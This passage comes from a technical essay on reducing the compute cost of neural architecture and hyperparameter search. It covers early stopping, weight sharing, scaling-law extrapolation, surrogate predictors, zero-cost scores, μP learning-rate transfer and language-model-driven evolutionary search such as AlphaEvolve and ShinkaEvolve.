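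*AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of early stopping to three existing search programs. One version uses successive halving and keeps about 80% of candidates each round. The other uses racing, which tests every candidate on five problems and then tests those remaining on one more per round. After each round, a statistical test removes candidates that are reliably worse than their rivals, so close rivals get more testing than obvious failures. The race ends when few enough candidates remain or two rounds pass without a removal.

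The researchers compared both adaptive versions with fixed amounts of testing, from one problem per candidate to the full set, and gave each method the same budget of test runs. They then ranked the resulting algorithms on new problems in 14 combinations of search program, task and language model. Racing ranked first in eight, and at least one of the two adaptive versions was in the top two in 13. Testing every candidate on every problem was usually among the worst choices, because the budget covered so few candidates. The adaptive versions examined 2.5 to 10.1 times as many.

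The number of tests a candidate needed depended on the task. In bin packing, every test problem ranked the candidates in the same order, so one problem was enough. On BBOB, a standard collection of mathematical functions to minimise, searches that tested each candidate once ended with a score of 0.20, while every other strategy scored above 0.33. Racing adapted to the task, averaging 7 tests per candidate in bin packing and 23 on BBOB.

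Nguyen and colleagues count test runs but not the compute the language model uses to write candidates. A search that examines ten times as many candidates needs a model to write ten times as many, so it saves compute overall only where testing a candidate takes much more compute than writing one.

### One network that holds every candidate

A search that uses early stopping still trains each new network from scratch. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* that earlier searches trained a network, measured its accuracy and then threw the weights away. Their method, ENAS, keeps the weights and reuses them in other candidates.

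ENAS builds one large network that contains every option at every position, each with its own weights. Each candidate is a part of this network and uses only that part's weights. In a search for a recurrent cell with 12 nodes, about 10^15 candidates share the weights between 66 pairs of nodes.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the program passes through the training data, draws candidates from a controller like Zoph and Le's, and adjusts the weights those candidates use. In the second, it freezes the weights and trains the controller, typically for 2,000 steps, scoring each proposal by its accuracy on a single batch of validation images. A trial therefore takes one quick calculation instead of hours of training. When training ends, the program scores several proposals the same way and retrains only the best from scratch.

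Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. Where ENAS selects one operation for each connection, DARTS computes all of them and takes a weighted average:

output = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

Here o(x) is the result of one operation, such as a convolution, and αₒ is an adjustable number that sets its share. Because the shares vary smoothly, DARTS can improve them by gradient descent. It adjusts α to reduce the loss on validation data, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on training data, and repeats. Strictly, each change in α should be judged with weights trained to completion for that α, but DARTS approximates those weights with a single training step. When the search ends, it keeps only the strongest operations.

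| Search | GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.45 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | a few | 2.76% |

All four results use cutout. Pham and colleagues put NASNet's compute somewhat lower, at 1,350 to 1,800 GPU-days, and claim a reduction of more than 1,000 times. The chips differ, but far too little to explain the gap. The DARTS figure excludes one GPU-day for choosing among four searches and 1.5 GPU-days for training the chosen architecture.

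### Why shared weights can mislead

A shared weight is a compromise between the candidates that use it. Suppose three designs share one weight. Design A works best when the weight is 4 and reaches an error of 3.0% there, while B and C work best at 1 and reach 3.5%. If the error rises, in percentage points, by the square of the distance from the ideal value, joint training settles on the average, 2. Design A then has an error of 7.0% and the other two have 4.5%, so the best design ranks last because its ideal weight is far from the others'.

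*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) argues that weight sharing prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance, and that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge. DARTS has a further problem because it scores a blend of operations that won't be used as the final network. With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and 0, the strongest operation makes up 58% of the mixture. Keeping only that one removes the other 42%.

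The practical harm from this is harder to establish. Pham and colleagues defended ENAS by comparing the whole network it found with a random one. The error rates were 4.23% and 5.86%, but they drew only one random network. Li and Talwalkar's random search nearly tied with DARTS, but it also ranked designs with shared weights, so the result is mainly evidence against DARTS's search algorithm rather than weight sharing.

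The comparison by Yang, Esperança and Carlucci is more relevant, because many of the methods they tested barely beat the average random design after normal training. Poor rankings could explain that result, but so could a search space in which nearly every design is good. As a sensible precaution, Liu and colleagues ran DARTS four times and chose among the four designs by training each from scratch for 100 passes, rather than relying on the shared weights.

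### Predicting a large run from small ones

For large language models, even one full trial may be too expensive. Researchers therefore train small models and fit a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as training compute grows. A common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−b)

where C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and b set the height and steepness of the curve.

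A hypothetical design has a loss, in bits per byte, of 1.400 after 1 unit of compute, 1.200 after 10 and 1.100 after 100. Its loss follows the formula E + A·C^(−b), where C is compute. The loss falls by 0.200 and then by 0.100, so each tenfold increase in compute brings half the previous improvement. Therefore 10^(−b) is 0.5 and b is about 0.301. The remaining improvements would be 0.050, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.100, so E is 1.000 and A is 0.400. The formula predicts a loss of 1.050 at 1,000 units, and the three small runs use 111 units in total.

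Now compare a second design that does worse in every small run:

| Compute | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.400 | 1.500 |
| 10 | 1.200 | 1.240 |
| 100 | 1.100 | 1.110 |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 1.050 | 1.045 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 1.025 | 1.013 |

A search that picked the winner at 100 units would choose A, but B does better on the fitted curves at anything much larger. The fit is sensitive to noise, though. If noise had raised A's third score by 0.01, from 1.100 to 1.110, its predicted score at 1,000 units would have risen by 0.02, to about 1.070. That increase is four times the difference between the designs. The formula also has three unknowns, so fitting it to three runs leaves no data to check it against. A careful researcher would repeat the small runs and add more sizes before trusting the crossover.

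### Training an agent on cheap experiments

In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a language model this kind of extrapolation. The model is given the best settings from experiments that need little compute, and gets up to five trials to find good settings for one that needs much more. The tasks cover architecture, learning rate and batch size, reinforcement-learning settings, and the mixture of training data. During the search, the program looks up each trial's result in tables built from more than a million GPU-hours of earlier experiments, so no new training runs are needed.

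The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples of successful searches, then used reinforcement learning to reward good proposals. They measured regret, which is 0 if the search finds the best setting and 1 if it finds only the worst. Average regret fell from 0.247 before training to 0.035 after both stages. It fell to 0.144 with the first stage alone and to 0.190 with reinforcement learning alone.

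In one example, with 2 billion tokens of training text, the best learning rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. The larger run used a model with 536 million parameters and ten times as much text. The untrained agent chose a rate of 0.0055, and the trained agent chose 0.00195, which gave a 0.67% better result. The trained agent's explanation was less convincing. It cited the model's size as the reason to choose a rate between the two earlier ones, although the new model was larger than both earlier models.

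These tests are easier than real research in one important way, because the agent chooses from a short list of options. The reinforcement-learning task has 18 combinations of settings, so five random trials would include the best one 28% of the time. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method would use 3.6 times less GPU time than starting afresh on each of 30 tasks. That figure is extrapolated from fewer tasks, and it depends on spreading the GPU time used by the low-compute experiments over all 30.

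### Improvements that depend on scale

Guo and colleagues also tested what happens when low-compute experiments favor the wrong setting. They trained their agent only on reinforcement-learning runs whose best setting was the worst one in the final test. The agent performed worse, and an older method that learns from past experiments reached a regret of about 0.43. Both recovered when the training data included more representative runs. The final test used different datasets as well as longer training, so training length alone may not explain the reversal.

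An advantage can also shrink with scale without reversing. For example, the Evolved Transformer's lead over the standard Transformer shrank at the largest model size. Researchers can predict and correct for some effects of scale, such as by using rules that transfer a learning rate from narrow networks to wide ones, but no such rule covers every change they might try.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggests that small trials often underestimate the most valuable improvements. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. They then trained models of several sizes and found that loss falls faster with compute for the Transformer than for the LSTM, the recurrent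 network it replaced, so a small trial understates the Transformer's advantage at larger scales. By extrapolating such differences and adding estimates from other papers, they explained a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to Transformers. That total depends heavily on the extrapolation.

Suppose a new design's compute efficiency relative to the old one grows with the fourth root of the size of the run. A design that needs twice as much compute as the old one in a small trial would need only a fifth as much in a run 10,000 times larger. A search limited to small trials would reject it. Hyperband would not help, because its longest run is still small.

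The remedy is to test some candidates, including a few that narrowly lost, at more than one size and compare how fast they improve as size increases. Gains found in short runs can be checked directly by training the winners for longer, for instance for an hour instead of ten minutes. These checks take a lot of compute. A search that tries 1,000 candidates at one unit of compute each, then retests the best ten at 100 units each, uses as much compute on the ten as on the thousand.

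## Predicting performance from a network's structure

Early stopping, shared weights and small-scale runs reduce the compute each trial needs, but all of them train something before judging a candidate. A researcher can also estimate a candidate's score from its design alone, using tools that range from statistical models of past trials to mathematical theory. These tools are mostly meant to reduce the number of trials rather than the compute each one needs, although some require many trials before they can predict anything.

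### Describing a network in numbers

A surrogate can learn from past trials only if researchers write each design as a list of numbers. *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein et al., 2019) describes an image classifier by its cell, the module that the network repeats. A cell has up to seven nodes, which are an input, an output and up to five operations. Each operation is a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution or a pooling step. Seven nodes allow 21 connections, so 21 zeros and ones record which connections exist, and five more entries record the operations. Researchers call this an adjacency-matrix encoding.

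Renumbering the operations changes this list without changing the network, which makes the list hard to learn from. The entries also depend on each other. For example, a connection from the input to an operation does nothing if the operation's result never reaches the output.

*BANANAS* (White, Neiswanger and Savani, 2019) proposed a path encoding, which describes a cell as a list of ones and zeros. Each entry stands for one possible route from input to output, such as "1×1 convolution, then pooling", and is 1 if the cell contains that route. If a route can have up to five operations, each of one of three kinds, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 possible routes. A cell with two separate branches has two ones and 362 zeros. Long routes rarely occur in randomly generated cells, and keeping only the 20 most likely entries worked as well as keeping all 364.

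Researchers then fit a model to the encodings and scores of trained networks. One option is boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Another is a Gaussian process, which predicts a score from the scores of similar designs, so researchers must define how similar two networks are. A third option, a neural network, needs no such definition, but a single one gives no measure of its uncertainty. Researchers therefore often train several from different random starting weights and use their average as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty.

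Predicting a network's performance from its structure relies on similar designs having similar scores. Ying and colleagues tested this by taking a random walk through their search space, swapping one operation or adding or removing one connection at each step. Scores stayed correlated between designs up to about six changes apart. Beyond that, one design's score did not help predict the other's.

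### Choosing the next trial

Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate to pick the next candidate, trains that candidate, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate. Always picking the candidate with the best prediction would keep the search close to designs it has already tried. Most versions therefore also favour candidates whose predictions are uncertain.

A common rule is to pick the candidate with the highest expected improvement. Suppose the lowest error rate so far is y_min, and the surrogate predicts an error of ŷ for a new candidate, with standard deviation σ. If the prediction follows a bell curve, then

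EI = ∫ (y_min − y) · N(y; ŷ, σ²) dy, taken over all y below y_min

 = (y_min − ŷ) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), where z = (y_min − ŷ)/σ

N is the bell curve with mean ŷ and variance σ², φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the standard curve to the left of z. Results worse than y_min count as zero improvement, because the searcher can keep the old design.

Suppose the best error so far is 6.0%. The surrogate predicts 5.9% for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so z is 1 and the expected improvement is 0.1 × 0.841 + 0.1 × 0.242 = 0.108 points. For candidate B it predicts 6.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so z is −0.2 and the expected improvement is −0.1 × 0.421 + 0.5 × 0.391 = 0.153 points. The rule picks B, although B has only a 42% chance of beating the current best and A has an 84% chance. If B's standard deviation were 0.3,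 its expected improvement would fall to 0.076 and the rule would pick A. The choice depends as much on the uncertainty estimates as on the predictions, so a search will rarely try unfamiliar designs if its surrogate is overconfident about them.

### BANANAS

BANANAS is a version of Bayesian optimisation that White, Neiswanger and Savani assembled by testing the options for each part separately. It works as follows:

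1. The program trains some random designs.
2. It fits several small neural networks to the results, using the path encoding.
3. It makes a pool of new candidates by changing one operation or connection in the best designs so far.
4. For each candidate, it draws one random value from the predicted range of error rates. It trains the candidates with the lowest values, ten at a time in the main tests, and returns to step 2.

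The random draw replaces expected improvement as the rule for choosing which candidates to try. The draw for an uncertain candidate is sometimes very low, so that candidate gets a trial. The draws also differ between candidates, which helps when many trials run in parallel. In tests, the random draw did slightly better than the other rules, but the choice of rule mattered less than the other choices.

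The researchers gave each method about 150 trained networks from the NAS-Bench-101 space and averaged 200 searches:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| BANANAS | 5.923% |
| Local search | 5.932% |
| Evolution | 6.109% |
| Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process | 6.267% |
| Random search | 6.341% |

The best design in the space has an error of 5.68%, so BANANAS closed 63% of the gap between random search and the best possible result. Local search closed 62% without a surrogate. It trains every design that is one change away from the best so far, and moves whenever it finds a better one. In this space, most of the benefit came from knowing that good designs are close to each other, which a search can exploit without a surrogate. The Gaussian process, which measured similarity by counting the differences between designs, closed only 11%.

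White, Neiswanger and Savani also ran BANANAS on the much larger DARTS space. It trained 100 designs for 50 passes each, which took 11.8 GPU-days, and its best design reached an error of 2.64%. The design published with DARTS, which took about five GPU-days to find, reached 2.68% when they retrained it on the same hardware. Repeated BANANAS searches varied by up to 0.1 points, so I would call the two methods tied in accuracy, though DARTS used less than half the GPU time.

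### Tables of finished trials

For those comparisons, the programs looked up each result in a table that Ying and colleagues had already filled, rather than training 150 networks 200 times over. Ying and colleagues had trained all 423,000 distinct cells in their space from three random starts at each of four training lengths (4, 12, 36 and 108 passes through the data). These roughly 5 million training runs took over 100 TPU-years. The AmoebaNet search, by comparison, trained 20,000 networks.

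Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a smaller table with results for three image datasets. Their cell has six connections with five options each, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 designs, though only 6,466 differ in what they compute. They trained 6,219 designs once, 1,621 twice and 7,785 three times, for a total of 32,816 runs. If those counts apply to each dataset, the total is about 98,000 full-length runs. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) lists a single run at 0.7, 1.4 or 4 GPU-hours, depending on the dataset, so the table would have taken about 23 GPU-years. The estimate is rough because White and colleagues allow about five hours for the runs listed at 0.7. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *NATS-Bench*, later added 32,768 designs that differ only in the width of their layers.

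Building these tables took far more trials than any single search would need, but thousands of experiments can reuse them. Ying and colleagues ran each of their search methods 500 times, which would have taken more than 900 TPU-years without the table. Evolution and two Bayesian optimisers overtook random search after about 25 trained networks, and matched its final result about five times as fast. TPE, another Bayesian optimiser, did no better than random search. Hyperband didn't give its usual speed-up, because ranking designs by short training runs is unreliable in this space.

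The tables also show that shared weights can lead a search to a very poor network. On NAS-Bench-201, Dong and Yang's random search reached an average accuracy of 93.70% on CIFAR-10 and ageing evolution reached 93.92%, where the best possible was 94.37%. DARTS reached only 54.30%, having chosen the option that passes data through unchanged for every connection. Dong and Yang suggest that its settings suited its own search space but not theirs. That is plausible, but a method that can fail this way needs to be checked with real trials in each new space.

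### Thirty-one predictors compared

White and colleagues compared 31 predictors on both tables and on two samples of trained networks from larger spaces, one with 23,000 designs and the other with 14,000. They tested 154 combinations of preparation time and time per prediction. In each test, a predictor ranked 200 random networks, and they compared its ranking with the true one. Their main measure was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of networks ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0 on average.

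On CIFAR-10 in NAS-Bench-201, only seven of the 31 prediction methods were the best choice at any combination of preparation time and prediction time. With a million seconds of preparation, enough to train about 56 networks, a boosted-tree surrogate reached a tau of 0.73, so it put about 86% of pairs of networks in the right order. Specialised neural networks did better when they had fewer trained networks to learn from. When each prediction could take minutes or hours, the most reliable method was to train the candidate for a while and add up its losses over the most recent pass through the data.

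Two zero-cost methods, SynFlow and Jacobian covariance, take about three seconds per network, and on the two tables both ranked networks better than every surrogate did after 30 hours of preparation. Training takes five hours per network, though, so 30 hours allows only six training runs, too few to expect much from a surrogate. The result is a good reason to use zero-cost scores at the start of a search, but it doesn't show that they can replace a surrogate later on. On the larger DARTS space, none of the six zero-cost methods did well.

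An encoding can also work less well in a larger search space. Given plenty of data, the BANANAS predictor ranked designs better than any other on NAS-Bench-101 but worse than any other on the larger DARTS space. White and colleagues attribute this mostly to its path encoding, which suits the varied cells of NAS-Bench-101 but becomes unwieldy in the DARTS space.

Ranking random networks is also easier than the ranking a search requires, because a search mostly compares close relatives of its best designs as it proceeds. To imitate this, the researchers took the best five of 50 random networks and made 200 test networks from them, each with up to three features changed. The surrogates did significantly worse on these, and many got even worse with more training data. Zero-cost methods and partial training did about as well as before. A tau of 0.73 on random designs therefore overstates how well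 a surrogate can rank the similar designs compared late in a search.

Different kinds of predictor make different mistakes, so combining them helps. White and colleagues gave a surrogate two extra inputs, the Jacobian covariance score and the losses from a partial training run. In some settings, the combined predictor's tau was 30% higher than that of the next-best predictor. A version that added only the Jacobian covariance score also sped up actual searches, and did better at every stage than the surrogate alone.

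### Scoring an untrained network

The idea behind NASWOT (neural architecture search without training), by Joseph Mellor and colleagues, is that a network will learn to tell images apart more easily if it already responds to them differently. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on when it is positive. NASWOT sends a small batch of images through the untrained network and records, for each image, which of these units are on. Each image i thus gets a code cᵢ of zeros and ones. The score is

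S = log |det K|, where Kᵢⱼ = M − d(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here M is the number of units, and d is the number of units in which two codes differ. Suppose there are ten units and two images. If the codes differ in five units, K has 10 on the diagonal and 5 elsewhere, so its determinant is 100 − 25 = 75 and the score is 4.3. If they differ in one unit, the determinant is 100 − 81 = 19 and the score is 2.9. If the codes are identical, the determinant is zero and the score is minus infinity. Jacobian covariance, the version that White and colleagues tested, applies the same idea to how the output responds to small changes in each image.

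SynFlow doesn't need images at all. It began as a way of deciding which weights to delete from a network. The method replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones, and adds up the outputs:

R = 1ᵀ |W_L| ··· |W₂| |W₁| 1

where W₁ to W_L are the weights of the L layers. It then multiplies each weight by the rate at which R changes with that weight, and adds up the results. For a simple chain of layers the total is L × R.

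R is the sum, over every route through the network, of the product of the weights along it. Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, where every weight is 0.5. It has six routes, each worth 0.25, so R is 1.5 and the score is 3. Using six hidden units instead doubles the number of routes to 12, the number of weights from 9 to 18, and the score to 6.

That example suggests a simpler explanation for SynFlow's success. It may work because it gives higher scores to larger networks, which tend to be more accurate in these search spaces. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) cites work by Ning and colleagues that found this bias in SynFlow, calling it essentially a smooth parameter counter, and in many other zero-cost scores. A researcher can count parameters or operations without running the network, and the survey *Neural Architecture Search* describes such counts as surprisingly competitive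 with all the leading zero-cost methods.

On larger tasks, parameter and operation counts often correlate more closely with accuracy than other zero-cost scores do. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) found this for published networks on ImageNet and on image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The survey also ran searches with a limit of 600 million operations per image. Searching for the network with the most operations under the limit gave results equal or very close to those of a search with shared weights.

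A newer score, ZiCo, uses statistics of the gradients, and its developers claimed it was the first to consistently beat parameter counts. *CoRA-NAS* retested it and found an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on NAS-Bench-201. Spearman's correlation usually gives higher values than Kendall's tau for the same ranking. In the space where designs differ only in layer width, however, parameter counts still did better. No single score reliably beat parameter counts in both kinds of space.

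Dong and Yang found, however, that networks with the same number of parameters varied in accuracy depending on how their operations were connected. The best cell in NAS-Bench-101 also isn't the one that takes the most computation. When every candidate has to fit the same budget, a useful score has to detect differences that counts of parameters or operations miss. A high correlation with accuracy across networks of all sizes is poor evidence that a score can do this. Zero-cost scores are most defensible as extra inputs to a surrogate. *CoRA-NAS* cites a comparison of 13 scores on 28 tasks in which none was best on all of them, but the scores contained substantial complementary information.

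### Predicting the weights

A hypernetwork is a neural network that takes a description of another network and outputs its weights. Dong and Yang cite two uses of hypernetworks in architecture search, from 2018 and 2019. To train a hypernetwork, a program picks a random design, generates its weights, runs the resulting network on a batch of data, and adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce that network's loss. After many rounds, the program can generate weights for a design it has never trained and immediately measure its accuracy. It then trains only the most promising designs in the normal way.

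A hypernetwork can generate different weights for each design, whereas shared weights have to be a compromise between designs. But generated weights are also approximations, and they may be better for common designs than for unusual ones, in which case the ranking again favours the wrong candidates. Training the hypernetwork also adds to the computation the search requires.

Dong and Yang published the trained weights of every network in their table, partly so that others could use them as correct answers for hypernetworks. White and colleagues compared 31 predictors, none of them a hypernetwork, so their results don't show whether hypernetworks rank designs better than a surrogate or a parameter count would.

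### Carrying a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one

Theory has been more useful for predicting training settings than for predicting accuracy. The best-known case is maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It scales starting weights and learning rates with the network's width, so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also suits a wide one.

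The argument is about how much one training step changes the signals inside the network. Take a hidden layer with n inputs. Each of its outputs is a sum

hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

over n inputs xⱼ, each of typical size 1. The starting weights are random with variance 1/n, so each has a typical size of 1/√n. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, and a sum of n such terms has a typical size of √n × 1/√n = 1. The signal therefore starts at the same size whatever the width.

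Training steps behave differently. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. These changes aren't random, because the gradient for Wᵢⱼ is proportional to xⱼ. The n changes all push hᵢ in the same direction instead of cancelling, and the total change is about

Δhᵢ ≈ n · η

If a layer is made 16 times as wide and the learning rate stays the same, one step changes its signals by about 16 times as much. A rate that worked well in the narrow network can therefore make the wide one unstable. Setting the learning rate to η₀/n, where n is the width, keeps the change at about η₀ at every width. This meets the general criterion for μP given in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026), that one step should change the signals by an amount that neither grows nor vanishes as width increases.

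The first layer's learning rate stays the same as the network gets wider, because its number of inputs doesn't grow. The output layer's weights start at about 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. Changes in the hidden signals line up with these weights, so at the usual size a single training step would change the final output by about √n.

If the best learning rate for the hidden layers is 0.004 at a width of 256, μP sets it to 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. The narrow network has about 1/256 as many hidden weights, so 100 tuning runs on it take about 39% of the computation of one full-width run on the same amount of data. Tuning the wide network with 100 runs would take 256 times as much computation as the 100 narrow runs. μP saves the trials that would otherwise go into retuning each architecture, but it does not identify which architecture is best.

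The derivation of μP assumes that weight changes stay aligned with the layer's inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested μP's assumptions on networks including language models and found that the assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, keeps the updates comparable across widths. They conclude that μP mainly acts as a warm-up, a period of small steps at the start, and that a modified warm-up schedule can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research in which learning-rate transfer works mainly early in training and lasts longer only with adjusted weight decay.

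In the common form of weight decay, each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times a fixed number, so dividing the learning rate by 16 also makes the decay 16 times weaker. Kosson and colleagues say their account also explains why μP needs the independent form, in which the decay doesn't depend on the learning rate. In *GQA-μP* (2026), the variance of the best learning rate across model sizes fell from 1.34 under standard scaling to 0.0475 with μP, and to 0.0055 when weight decay was scaled too. That first drop was the larger one, so I don't think weight decay makes μP redundant in every set-up.

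*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that weight decay made transfer more predictable but, for runs with a fixed number of steps, left large networks further from their best possible loss. Transfer became less reliable when the amount of training grew with model size in the most compute-efficient proportion, which is how developers would want to train large models. The right weight decay for that case is still unknown.

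Proofs have lagged well behind practice. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that a learning rate transfers across widths appeared in 2026 and covers linear networks. The layers of these networks only multiply and add, and nobody trains language models of this kind.

### Changing a program only after a proof

A perfect predictor would prove that a change is an improvement before anyone tried it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that works this way. It starts with code for solving problems and a proof searcher, which works through possible proofs. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code and whatever is known about the environment, along with a utility function that defines success.

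The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of continuing to search

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the procedure formally. Once the machine has checked the proof, it hands control to the new code, which can rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber argues that any such change is globally optimal, because the proof must show that making it now is better than continuing to search for a better one. The guarantee is only as reliable as the axioms, and it doesn't ensure that the machine ever finds a proof.

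In principle, a machine that judges changes by proof is the limiting case of sample efficiency, because it needs no trials. This is hard to achieve for trained neural networks because their usefulness depends on data nobody has seen yet. The axioms would have to describe the source of future images or text precisely enough to derive an error rate, and anyone who could write that description would have little need for a network to learn it from examples.

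Statistical bounds can guarantee a network's accuracy to within a margin from a sample of test data, but they are too loose to distinguish the differences in accuracy that matter in architecture search. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that requires no knowledge of the network, puts the true accuracy within about 1.4 percentage points of the accuracy measured on 10,000 test images, with 95% confidence. Narrowing that margin to 0.05 points would take about 7.4 million images. This method also requires training the network first and assuming that future data will resemble the test data.

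A proof searcher could avoid statistics by following every step of training as exact arithmetic. That would amount to running the trial inside the proof, with much more computation, and it would prove only how the network scores on data the machine already has.

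## Evolutionary search with language models

The searches that produced AmoebaNet and the Evolved Transformer changed networks at random and relied on trials to find the few changes that helped. A language model can write the changes instead, and because it has learned from a great deal of code and research, its edits should help more often than random ones. The search still keeps or discards each program according to its measured score in a trial.

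Suppose one in 1,000 random edits improves a program, compared with one in 20 of a language model's edits. A search that uses the model then needs a fiftieth as many trials per improvement. But random edits take almost no computation to generate, while the model uses computation to write every candidate. If the total computation is N·c + R, where N is the number of trials, c is the computation per trial and R is the computation spent on reasoning, then R grows with every program the model writes.

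Angelica Chen, David Dohan and David So, who had worked on the Evolved Transformer, applied the method to network architectures in *EvoPrompting* (2023). Language models have broad knowledge of networks but can misinterpret the one they are editing, so many edits fail before training starts. In *GraphIR* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested for this weakness with 120 questions about how the parts of a network's code depend on each other, such as which operation produced a given value. The average score was 0.41 out of 1 when the model was given only the code, and 0.50 when it was also given a summary of the network's structure.

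### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2024, used evolutionary search with a language model to find new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, extended the method to algorithms and low-level code for chips. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.

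One standard test asks for 26 circles that fit inside a unit square without overlapping and have the largest possible total radius. The starting program might place 26 tiny circles at fixed points. Each cycle then has five steps:

1. The archive holds earlier programs and their scores. Many systems divide it into islands, which are separate populations that exchange programs only now and then. Another common technique, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so one successful design can't crowd out the rest.
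2. The search picks a parent program, for instance by choosing an island and then drawing a program from it at random.
3. It assembles a prompt. In *FrugalEvo* (2026), this contains the task description, the parent, some other programs for reference, their results and summaries of earlier attempts.
4. The language model writes a changed program. In the circle problem, it might replace the fixed positions with a call to a numerical optimiser.
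5. The evaluator runs the new program, checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the archive.

A candidate in this problem can itself be a search program. If it tries 10,000 arrangements of circles and returns the best, the evaluator still counts one trial. A low trial count may therefore mean that the language model found a good optimiser to call and the optimiser did most of the searching.

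The count also leaves out human work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, which defines a good solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

### Three savings in ShinkaEvolve

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is designed to get good results from fewer programs. It changes how the search picks parent programs, which candidates it runs and which language model writes them.

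Hill climbing, which always edits the best program so far, makes fast progress at first but soon gets stuck. ShinkaEvolve instead picks programs to edit at random, with better programs more likely to be picked. On the circle problem, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that this method kept improving after hill climbing had levelled off, and that it also beat random search.

The second way to save is to reject near-duplicates before running them. An embedding model turns each program into a list of numbers, with similar programs getting similar lists. The search discards a new program if its list is too close to an old one's. A language model can also judge whether the program is really new. Skipping identical copies saved trials in the 20-choice problem for the same reason. But the saving is only in c, because the language model has already written the rejected program.

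ShinkaEvolve also chooses among several language models. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, mostly using the models whose edits have helped most. The evidence for this part is unclear, because the paper describes the improvement over an equal mix of models as slight in one passage and significant in another. Rejecting near-duplicates had a strong effect in the same tests, which all used the circle problem.

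### How many trials the systems report

The table groups published counts by task. Comparing counts across tasks would mean little, because a trial may take a fraction of a second in one task and hours in another.

| Task | System | Reported count |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates depth-first search | EvoPrompting | 1,600 trained networks |
| Network that imitates depth-first search | SPARK | 57 trained networks |
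| Packing 26 circles | AlphaEvolve | a score, but no count |
| Packing 26 circles | ShinkaEvolve | about 150 programs |
| Cap sets, a problem in combinatorics | FunSearch | millions of programs; 4 of 140 runs reached the target |
| Attention layers for language models | ASI-Arch | 1,773 trials, 20,000 GPU-hours |

ASI-Arch (2025) is the closest of these to the architecture searches at Google. Language models propose new attention layers, write the code and analyse the results. Each trial involves training a language model, and the search used 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 830 GPU-days. Its developers describe 106 of the resulting designs as state of the art.

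The two figures for depth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, seem directly comparable. *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARK, which divides a network's code into its components and the connections between them. The language model chooses which of the two to change, writes an instruction, and then edits only that part. Quick checks reject broken code before training. SPARK's best network reached 83.74% accuracy on inputs unlike its training data, compared with 68.14% for EvoPrompting. Liu and colleagues divide 1,600 by 57 to claim a 28-fold gain in efficiency.

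That ratio needs correcting because it compares EvoPrompting's whole budget with what SPARK had used when it found its best network, although EvoPrompting may have found its best much earlier. SPARK also used DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, so part of the gain may come from a better model. The ratio also doesn't count model calls, and each SPARK proposal takes at least three.

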